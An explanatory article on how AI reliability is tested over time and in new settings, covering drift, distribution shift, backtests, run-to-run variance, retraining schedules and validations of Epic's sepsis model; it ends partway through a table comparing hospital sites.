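# Testing whether AI systems stay reliable over time and in new settings

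## Why passing a test once does not settle reliability

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a system to do its job over a stated period and under stated conditions. Developers usually judge an AI system's reliability by a test score, which is the share of cases with known answers that it gets right. That score describes one version of the system on one set of cases at one date. It may not hold a year later, in a different hospital or in another language. To find out, researchers run tests for a long time, repeat them on a schedule, or carry them out in many settings.

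In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the engineering definition of reliability to AI. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence counts only while those conditions stay materially the same, so it stops counting when somebody changes the model, the documents it draws on or its tools. Average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures capability, and a system with a high average can still be unreliable.

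Industry practice was slow to account for changes after deployment. CRISP-DM, the de facto standard procedure for data-mining projects, stops at deployment. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) added a phase for monitoring and maintenance, arguing that a model making decisions over a long period will lose accuracy as its environment changes. This loss can be hard to notice. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that a broken program usually crashes or returns an error, whereas a machine-learning system can stay online and return well-formed answers while their quality falls.

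### What can change after the test

Drift is a change in a deployed system's performance or behavior after testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift often causes drift, but some shifts are harmless, and a system can drift without one.

The most familiar source of drift is change in the world outside the system. A model's inputs keep changing even after the model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers learned in training) no longer change. For example, new patients arrive, a clinic buys a different scanner, or a data feed starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit.

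A model may also change while its name stays the same. A company that hosts a language model can replace the weights, or the instructions and filters around them, and customers may notice only that the answers are different. Customers also change the system when they rewrite a prompt or connect a new tool. Pan and colleagues recommend that customers document every such change and retest whatever it affects.

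A system's reliability can also change as it accumulates state. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and seeing the results. It works from a growing record of its own earlier steps, and some agents store notes for later sessions. The thousandth step can therefore go wrong in ways the first could not, even if the weights and surroundings are the same. Pan and colleagues list reliance on stale memory among the typical failures of such loops.

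Finally, people change how they use the system. A nurse may stop double-checking an alarm that has been right fifty times, or stop responding to one that has been false fifty times. Evidence for this is thin. The term for this change in users' behaviour, "interpretive drift", comes from a workshop remark recorded in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

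In practice, these causes of failure mix. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure, which the language model presents as current. The technician accepts it and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, the most common difficulty was tracing a fault to its origin, which came up in 31 of the 94 sources.

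### Kinds of distribution shift

The inputs x that a system receives and their right answers y follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each answer is given the input. A common classification of the ways this distribution can change comes from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which gathered the field's competing names into one list.

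In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, gives the example of shoppers who buy different things as the seasons change while fraudsters keep using the same methods. A model trained on few December purchases may do badly on them even though fraud has not changed.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu, which is more common in some seasons than in others. Flu patients have the same symptoms in July and January, but there are more of them in January. Suppose that 60% of people with flu have a cough and fever, against 10% of everyone else. If 5% of a clinic's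 visitors have flu, the probability that a visitor with those symptoms has it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. If 30% have flu, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. A model that learned its probabilities in summer will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of flu in winter.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of soft drink names in the United States. The same drink is called "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, so a model that labels it correctly in the first region is wrong in the second. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

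These kinds of shift can overlap. In the flu example, the probability of illness given the symptoms rose from 24% to 72%. That is a change in p(y|x), and Dolin and colleagues list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds an assumption to its definition of covariate shift to keep it from overlapping with label shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in p(x, y), so a paper that reports concept drift may have found only that the inputs changed.

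### How the mix of cases moves a score

Overall accuracy is an average over settings, weighted by how common each setting is. If setting 1 makes up a share w₁ of all cases and the system is right on a fraction a₁ of them, and so on for the others, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a system that reads paper forms gets 95% of typed forms right but only 60% of handwritten ones. In an office where 90% of forms are typed, its overall accuracy will be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The office then takes over a branch whose customers mostly write by hand, and the combined mix becomes half typed and half handwritten. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. That is a drop of 14 points, even though the model hasn't changed and reads each kind of form as well as it did when it was tested.

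Overall accuracy can hide a real decline. If the mix stays at 90% typed forms and 10% handwritten, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on typed forms but falls from 60% to 51% on handwritten ones, overall accuracy is still 91.5% (86.4 + 5.1). Dolin and colleagues warn of this with subgroups of patients, and *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, makes the general point that failures often affect a small part of the inputs and do not show up in overall metrics.

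Accuracy figures for each setting are more useful than the overall figure because a new site can weight them by its own share of cases in each setting to forecast its overall accuracy. The forecast holds only if accuracy within each setting stays the same, which concept drift can prevent. Someone must also have thought to test each setting beforehand. If the original test contained no handwritten forms, the new site has no accuracy figure to use for them.

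### The basic test designs

In a long continuous run, testers let a system work for days, or for thousands of steps, without a reset. They keep the assignment, the model and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) the same while the system's own state builds up. Errors that build on earlier errors appear in these runs and hardly anywhere else. But if an agent starts failing in week nine of a single run, testers cannot tell whether the cause was its long history, harder work that week, or chance. To tell these causes apart, they need several runs and, ideally, a fresh copy of the agent that starts in week nine with the same task.

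A fixed panel is a set of test questions that testers keep unchanged and ask again on a schedule. Because the questions and marking stay the same, a change in the score points to a change in the model or service, or to chance. A panel can't detect when real users begin to ask about something else, and its answer key can go out of date, for example when a country's finance minister changes. Each question is also usually asked without any earlier history, so the panel doesn't test the effects of accumulated state. If the questions are public, a later version of the model may have been trained on them, which would raise its score without improving anything else.

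In a backtest, researchers train a model on data up to one date and score it on data from later dates. Because the later outcomes are already recorded, researchers can test a fixed model against ten years of change in an afternoon. But the records don't reflect the model's own influence, since no doctors were acting on its alarms and no fraudsters were trying to evade it. A backtest also covers only the kinds of change that occurred during the period, and it overstates the model's performance if information from after the cut-off date gets into the training data.

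External validation means testing a system on people, places or data that had no part in building it, preferably at several sites. The model again stays the same, but the place changes instead of the date. Sites differ in many ways at once, including their patients, their equipment and how their staff enter records, so a poor result at one hospital shows that there is a problem but not what caused it. Good results at five hospitals are some evidence that the system will work at a sixth, though the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose the five. The results also don't show whether the system will still work next year.

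### When the right answers arrive late or never

All of these designs need ground truth, the independently established right answer against which testers score an output. Archives and question banks already contain it, but in live use it often comes late. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains days or weeks later, and a medical outcome may take years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval the blind period. Some answers never come, and Naveed and colleagues note that corrective action can be the reason. A bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether it was legitimate. If doctors treat a patient in response to an alarm, the predicted illness may not develop, which makes a correct alarm look false.

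While they wait, operators can monitor the inputs and outputs. Dolin and colleagues distinguish two statistical tests that are easy to confuse. The first has the null hypothesis that the data distribution is the same before and after deployment. The second has the null hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the users choose. Operators can test for a shift in the inputs without knowing the right answers, which they would need to measure performance directly. But an input shift is a poor proxy for a fall in performance, since it can set off an alarm when no harm has occurred.

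Drift can also do harm without setting off an alarm. A frozen model's output depends only on its input (and perhaps on a random draw), so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs. Any statistic computed from the two also stays the same, however many answers have become wrong. Solozobov's experiment fits this reasoning. He introduced artificial shifts into a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. His combined indicators caught every case in which the inputs changed, but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. This is a preprint by one independent author, and the shifts were synthetic, so the perfect detection rate probably says little about messier data. The failure to detect concept drift is a more solid result, because it follows from the mathematics. It is also a real threat,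 since fraudsters have every reason to make their payments look like everyone else's.

One common partial remedy is to estimate accuracy from the model's own stated confidence. This works as long as answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but concept drift breaks that match, and the estimate then tends to be too high, according to Solozobov. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers another, a method with statistical guarantees against both false alarms and missed deterioration, but only under certain assumptions. When concept drift occurs without a change in the inputs, there seems to be no substitute for paying someone to determine the right answers for at least a sample of recent cases.

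### Chance variation between runs

Even when the correct answers are available immediately and contain no errors, a system's score can change when the system has not. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on agents that repair software. They tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran every combination ten times on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary. One model at temperature 0 scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. If a tester had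 happened to get the high score in January and the low one in March, the unchanged system would have appeared to decline by more than five points.

How much a score varies between runs of the same test depends on how many questions the system gets right only some of the time. If the system answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, independently each time, the variance of the score over n fixed questions is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n². Questions that the system always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the variance. If the system has a 50% chance on 20 questions of a 100-question test and always gets the same result on the rest, the standard deviation of its score is about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, 200 of them at 50%, it is about 0.7 points.

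Scores do not always change much when a test is repeated. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation was on a benchmark of only 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. But individual results can change even when the total is steady. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

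Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as separate from accuracy. For each task, they estimate the success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 gets a consistency of 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task gets 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first agent lets a user learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

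The remedy is to repeat the test at each date, which Bjarnason and colleagues recommend and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) adopts for coding agents. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a five-point fall is suspicious but not conclusive. Averaging ten runs at each date reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.8 points, and a five-point fall is then very unlikely to be chance. Ten runs cost ten times as much in computing, and showing that a failure is rare takes far more trials than that.

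## Frozen models tested on later data

A backtest can show how quickly a frozen model loses accuracy. Researchers first score the model on held-out records from before the cut-off date to measure its initial accuracy. Then they score it on records from one month after the cut-off, two months after, and so on. Because any single cut-off date could be unusual, they repeat this with many dates and plot the scores against the model's age, the time since its training data ended.

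A falling score can mean that the model is out of date, or that the later records are harder for every model. The invented scores below show how to separate these causes. Each row shows scores for a model trained on one year of data.

| Trained on | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 88 | 80 | 74 |
| 2021 | 83 | 86 | 81 |
| 2022 | 76 | 82 | 85 |

The 2020 model's score drops from 88 to 74 in two years, a loss of 14 points. A model trained on 2022 data scores only 85 in 2022, so 3 of those points come from a harder test year, and retraining would recover the other 11. Users can therefore read across a row to see how much worse their results will get, and down a column to see how much of that loss they could avoid with a newer model.

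### The study behind the 91% figure

The best-known backtest of this kind is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model: a linear regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees (both of which combine many decision trees), and a neural network. They applied each type to 32 datasets covering next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 stocks. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, to learn whether models get worse when nothing in the data would alarm a user, and kept only models that predicted well at the start.

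They then simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one they drew a random start date and a random age dT, trained a model on the year of data before the start date t₀, and compared its mean squared error (MSE) at the two times:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A value of 1 means that the model's squared error is the same as when the model was new, and a value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

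Some models stayed near 1 for years, others declined slowly, and some collapsed after a long stable period. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then broke down, although the data had not changed in any particular way. A linear regression on the same dataset stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the median error hardly moved but the gap between the best and worst quarters of the results widened, so a user who checked only the median error would have missed the problem. Errors also sometimes rose and fell with the seasons, even in the airport and hospital data, where the outcomes had no visible seasonal pattern.

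The paper is mostly known for reporting degradation "in 91% of cases", which is often repeated as a claim that 91% of AI models degrade. The cases are 128 pairings of a dataset with a model type, so 91% is about 116 pairings. Vela and colleagues do not say how far the error had to rise for a pairing to count, so some of the 116 may have declined only slightly. Every model predicted a number from tables of records, learned from a single year of data, and was never retrained. The study included no language models or image classifiers, so the pairings are not a sample of AI systems in general. The data from fifteen airports in one country are also not fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

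The relative error also mixes the two causes that the invented table separates. If a stock's price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the mean squared error quadruples, even though the forecasts are as useful as before.

Vela and colleagues argue that this "AI aging" differs from drift in the data, since some of their models did not get worse despite years of shifting data. That seems too strong, because a frozen model computes the same function every day, so its expected error can change only if the data change. Their results do support the narrower claim that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same small shift, and that the size of a shift poorly predicts how much a model will get worse.

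In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used the records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each of 242 outcomes, such as a diagnosis or an abnormal laboratory result within three months, they trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. They counted a shift only if the newer model was better by a statistically significant and clinically meaningful margin. Of 1,010 such comparisons, 9.7% showed a shift across the whole population.

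They also had an algorithm search each task for a group of patients on whom the older model did worse, and it found one in 93.0% of tasks. That figure is probably too high, because the algorithm could use the outcome itself to define the group (for example, people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer), which makes a disadvantaged group easier to find. The 9.7% figure covers only avoidable losses in models a year out of date, so it doesn't contradict the 91% figure, which counts any rise in error over longer periods.

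### The temporal degradation score

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, devised a way to reduce a table like the invented one to a single rate. Let S(t'→t) be the score of a model trained on data from time t' and tested on data from time t. Then

D(t'→t) = −(S(t'→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t' − t),

where the sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. The temporal degradation score for a test year is the slope of the straight line that best fits D across the training years.

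For the test year 2021 in the table, the three values are:

- D(2020→2021) = −(80 − 86) × (−1) = −6
- D(2021→2021) = 0
- D(2022→2021) = −(82 − 86) × (+1) = 4

The best-fitting line through −6, 0 and 4 rises by 5 points a year. The minus sign is needed because models usually do worse on data from either side of their training year. Without it, the values would be 6, 0 and 4, and the line would be almost flat. The same calculation gives slopes of 6 for the test year 2020 and 5.5 for 2022, so the overall score is the average of the three slopes, 5.5 points a year.

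Luu and colleagues calculated this score for eight tasks using GPT-2, an early language model that they trained further on labelled examples for each task. Performance fell fastest, by 7.72 points per period, in guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, followed by 5.46 points in identifying which of three outlets had published a news article. It fell by 1.38 points in summarising news and by only 0.26 in predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The periods were a year long for some tasks and two years or more for others, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

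The party task shows how much the column comparison matters. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 out of 100 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve. But even a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from that year. About 30 of the 43 points lost were therefore due to old training data, and the rest to tweets that had become harder to classify.

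### What sets the speed of decline

Models can lose accuracy at different rates even when their data comes from the same source. The party task and a task that sorts names in tweets into people, places and organisations both used Twitter, but models lost only 0.96 points per period on the second. A likely reason is that politicians talk about different things each year, while the words that mark a name as a person's change much less. The balance of the parties in the party dataset also changed, from two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to roughly the reverse in 2020, which probably added to the difference.

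*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast when it measured how well general-purpose language models predict text published after the models' release. Performance stayed steady on new Wikipedia text but tended to worsen on BBC news. Another language model, used to classify about 500 samples from the two sources, labelled 98% of the Wikipedia samples as historical and 92% of the BBC samples as recent. An article written last month about the history of India contains mostly information that a two-year-old model has already learned. A tester who chose such articles for their recent dates would conclude that the model's performance had not declined.

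A change in the inputs is not enough to predict a decline either. While looking for datasets for *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined the same kind of card-fraud data that Solozobov used. Of 428 input variables, 190 had shifted significantly between the first and second halves of the period, but models trained on the first half did not get consistently worse on the second.

The model and its training period also matter. Vela and colleagues trained one neural network on a full year of weather data and another on only three months. The second network's errors followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks, presumably because it was tested on kinds of weather missing from its training data. More history is not always better, though, since older records may describe relationships that no longer hold.

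### Trying to anticipate the future

If models change in a regular way as developers update them, next year's model might be predictable from earlier ones. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea without letting any method use future data. They trained a model on one period after another, each time starting from the previous weights, and saved every version. The baseline was to keep using the latest version.

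They tried three ways of calculating better weights from the saved versions. One was to average the past versions. Another was to multiply the latest weights by a number slightly below 1, in the hope of making the model less overconfident. The most ambitious was to extend the line from the previous weights through the current ones:

θ(future) = θ(now) + α × (θ(now) − θ(previous)) / Δt,

where θ stands for the weights, Δt for the time between the two versions and α for the size of the step. They also compared established training methods, including training on all the data so far and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises large changes to what the model has already learned. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the following three to ten years.

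| Method | Sex of people in yearbook photos | Topic of news headlines | Subject of scientific papers | Land use in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past versions | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extending the line | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Training on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

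No method consistently beat the latest version. The two that did slightly better on one task did worse on others, in one case by 14 points. Shrinking the weights made almost no difference on these four tasks, because the best multiplier was 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. Shrinking helped a little on news text, but extending the line made predictions there clearly worse. Even when Madaan and colleagues broke their own rule and used future data to choose α, the best value was often below 1, which shortens the step. Sometimes it was negative, which means the weights should have moved backwards.

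Their largest model had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models might behave differently. But their general objection applies to models of any size. Without a justified assumption about how the world will change, past versions of a model contain no information about which of many possible futures will occur. New data helped far more. On news summaries, a model left unchanged from January 2012 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than one updated every month.

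### A model that stayed accurate

Google uses a frozen model to predict how long virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, will run. Its scheduling software uses the predictions to choose a physical computer for each virtual machine. Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) report in *LAVA* that Google could update the model as often as once a week, but that its accuracy was still high a month after training. They also say that accuracy is stable for several months, yet that the model needs retraining about once a month to keep it high. The safest reading is that accuracy stays high for weeks and then declines slowly. The researchers attribute the decline to customers bringing new kinds of work and to changes in how existing work behaves.

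The system limits the harm from a wrong prediction by making a new one while the machine is running, using the time the machine has run so far. On the task of predicting whether a machine will last more than seven days, the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) is 0.8 at the start and rises above 0.9 once the machine has completed 40% of its life. A somewhat outdated model can still be useful if it keeps receiving new evidence about the case it is predicting.

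Ground truth also comes quickly here. About 88% of the machines run for less than an hour, and the production model treats every lifetime over seven days as seven days, so Google never waits more than a week for a training label. Few hospitals or banks get labels that quickly. The evidence comes from the model's own developers and concerns one company's data centres, but it shows that performance can decline slowly enough for ordinary maintenance to handle.

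### When retraining helps and when it hurts

Retraining works best when the data includes recent correct answers as well as recent inputs. In the party task, Luu and colleagues first gave the model trained on labelled tweets from 2015 extra training on unlabelled text from 2020. Its score on 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Training on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0.

How often to retrain is partly a question of money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the best schedule as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes, which requires a forecast of how the model will perform. A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose that each retraining costs c, that accuracy falls by r points a month, and that each lost point costs k a month. Retraining every T months then costs, on average,

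c/T + krT/2 per month,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(kr)). If retraining costs $20,000, accuracy falls by one point a month and each lost point costs $10,000 a month, the best interval is two months. If accuracy falls only a quarter as fast, it is four months. The formula assumes a steady decline, so it offers no protection against the sudden collapses that Vela and colleagues found.

Dasari compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when an alarm goes off, using 3,933 simulated runs with a limit on the number of retrainings and a delay before each new model came into use. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the schedule did better after both sudden and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data. The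 threshold alarm often used up its retrainings on random noise before the real change came. The statistical alarm tended to miss gradual change and left many of its retrainings unused.

Scheduled retraining did worse when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, probably because a model trained on one pattern came into use just as the other returned. A schedule can also fail if retraining takes longer than the interval between runs. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each new model took 520 steps to train and install. The system could not start a second retraining while the first was under way, so it missed every other scheduled run.

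When models also made a small update after every case, no retraining policy differed from never fully retraining by a practically significant amount in any of 54 comparisons. But the simulation gave the model the right answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a bank has to wait for fraud complaints. Dasari's single-author preprint also used only a simple linear model and added artificial changes even to the real datasets. The failures of the alarms are easier to generalise than the size of the schedule's advantage.

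Retraining can also damage a model that was working. Vela and colleagues write that the new training may erase something the old model had learned, fail to settle on a good solution, or give a different result because of a different random starting point. They note that health care and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for such reasons. One safeguard is to score the old and new models on the same recent labelled cases before replacing the old one. This means comparing two entries in the last column of the invented table.

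## Medical models in new hospitals and clinics

A backtest measures how a model performs at a different time in the same place. A prediction model may also be less reliable in a hospital that buys it, because the developer trained it on patients elsewhere. Researchers have tested two medical systems in several new settings. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well below its developer's figures when outside researchers tested it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease ran into practical problems in its first clinics in Thailand, but its accuracy largely held up there and later in India.

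### An alarm that fell short in Michigan

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, added a sepsis alarm to that software. The first version multiplied values from a patient's record by fixed weights and turned the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

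In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported.

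The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 3, and four patients without it score 7, 4, 2 and 1. There are 12 ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient who scored 9 outscores all four patients without sepsis, the patient who scored 6 outscores three of them, and the patient who scored 3 outscores two, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

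An AUC of 0.63 doesn't mean the model was right about 63% of patients. The AUC also doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, and a hospital needs to know both to work out how many of its alerts will be right.

At the Michigan hospital's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It caught the other 843, or 33%. Its specificity (the share of people without the condition for whom it correctly raised no alert) was 83%, so about 17% of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, or roughly 6,100, had false alarms. In total, about 6,950 stays had an alert, or 18% of all stays, which agrees with the "nearly 7000" in NEJM Journal Watch. The alert was correct in 843 of them, or 12%, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

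Even a correct alert was not always useful. Most of the 843 patients received timely antibiotics, and it is unclear how much the alerts helped them. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts. These patients probably had the most to gain.

### Which scores count, and what counts as sepsis

Epic disputed the study, which defined sepsis differently from Epic's own analysis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary by the university's health-policy institute, IHPI, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's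 analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The patients, the definition of sepsis and the dating of its onset all differed between the two analyses, so the drop to 0.63 does not measure the effect of moving to a new hospital.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier.

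| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Up to the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Up to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate measurement (another blood test) counted as the sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. When scores recorded after such an order were removed, the model did no better than chance.

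Part of that fall occurs because the model has less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. So the Epic model's reliance on doctors' behaviour probably explains some of its loss, and the rest is because sepsis is hard for any model to predict before a clinician suspects it.

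Timing also complicates comparisons between hospitals. Outside validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Kamran and colleagues got a wider range from one set of patients at one hospital by changing only which scores they counted.

### Sicker patients and a new disease

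A 2023 research letter compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. If so, they would be less useful in the hospitals that most need an alarm. But these factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

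COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital's first case. The average number of patients per day across the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but the number who set off an alert rose from 953 (9%) to 1,363 (21%). Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

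Some of the rise in the percentage came from the mix of cases, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%, so at least 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than, or different from, those the hospitals had treated before.

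Wong and colleagues measured a change in workload, not a fall in accuracy, because they did not check whether the extra alerts were right. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so alerts about them were not necessarily wrong. But hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead a nurse to follow the wrong procedure.

### A version tuned to each hospital

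Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, four years after the first. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it locally. A hospital labels the patients in its past records who had sepsis, then uses those records to adjust the model's parameters before staff receive any alerts. Tuning can adapt the model to, for example, how often that hospital's nurses record a temperature and what its typical patients are like. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

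In 2025 Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi published a validation of the new version in emergency departments. Both then took part in a larger study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered four health systems and 227,091 patient encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The researchers collected data from the day each system began using the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version was better at every site and every threshold.

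The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. It therefore did not depend on clinicians' suspicions as the first version had. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, and this time the outside test's results largely matched the developer's.

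The sites still differed a great deal. To compare them, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
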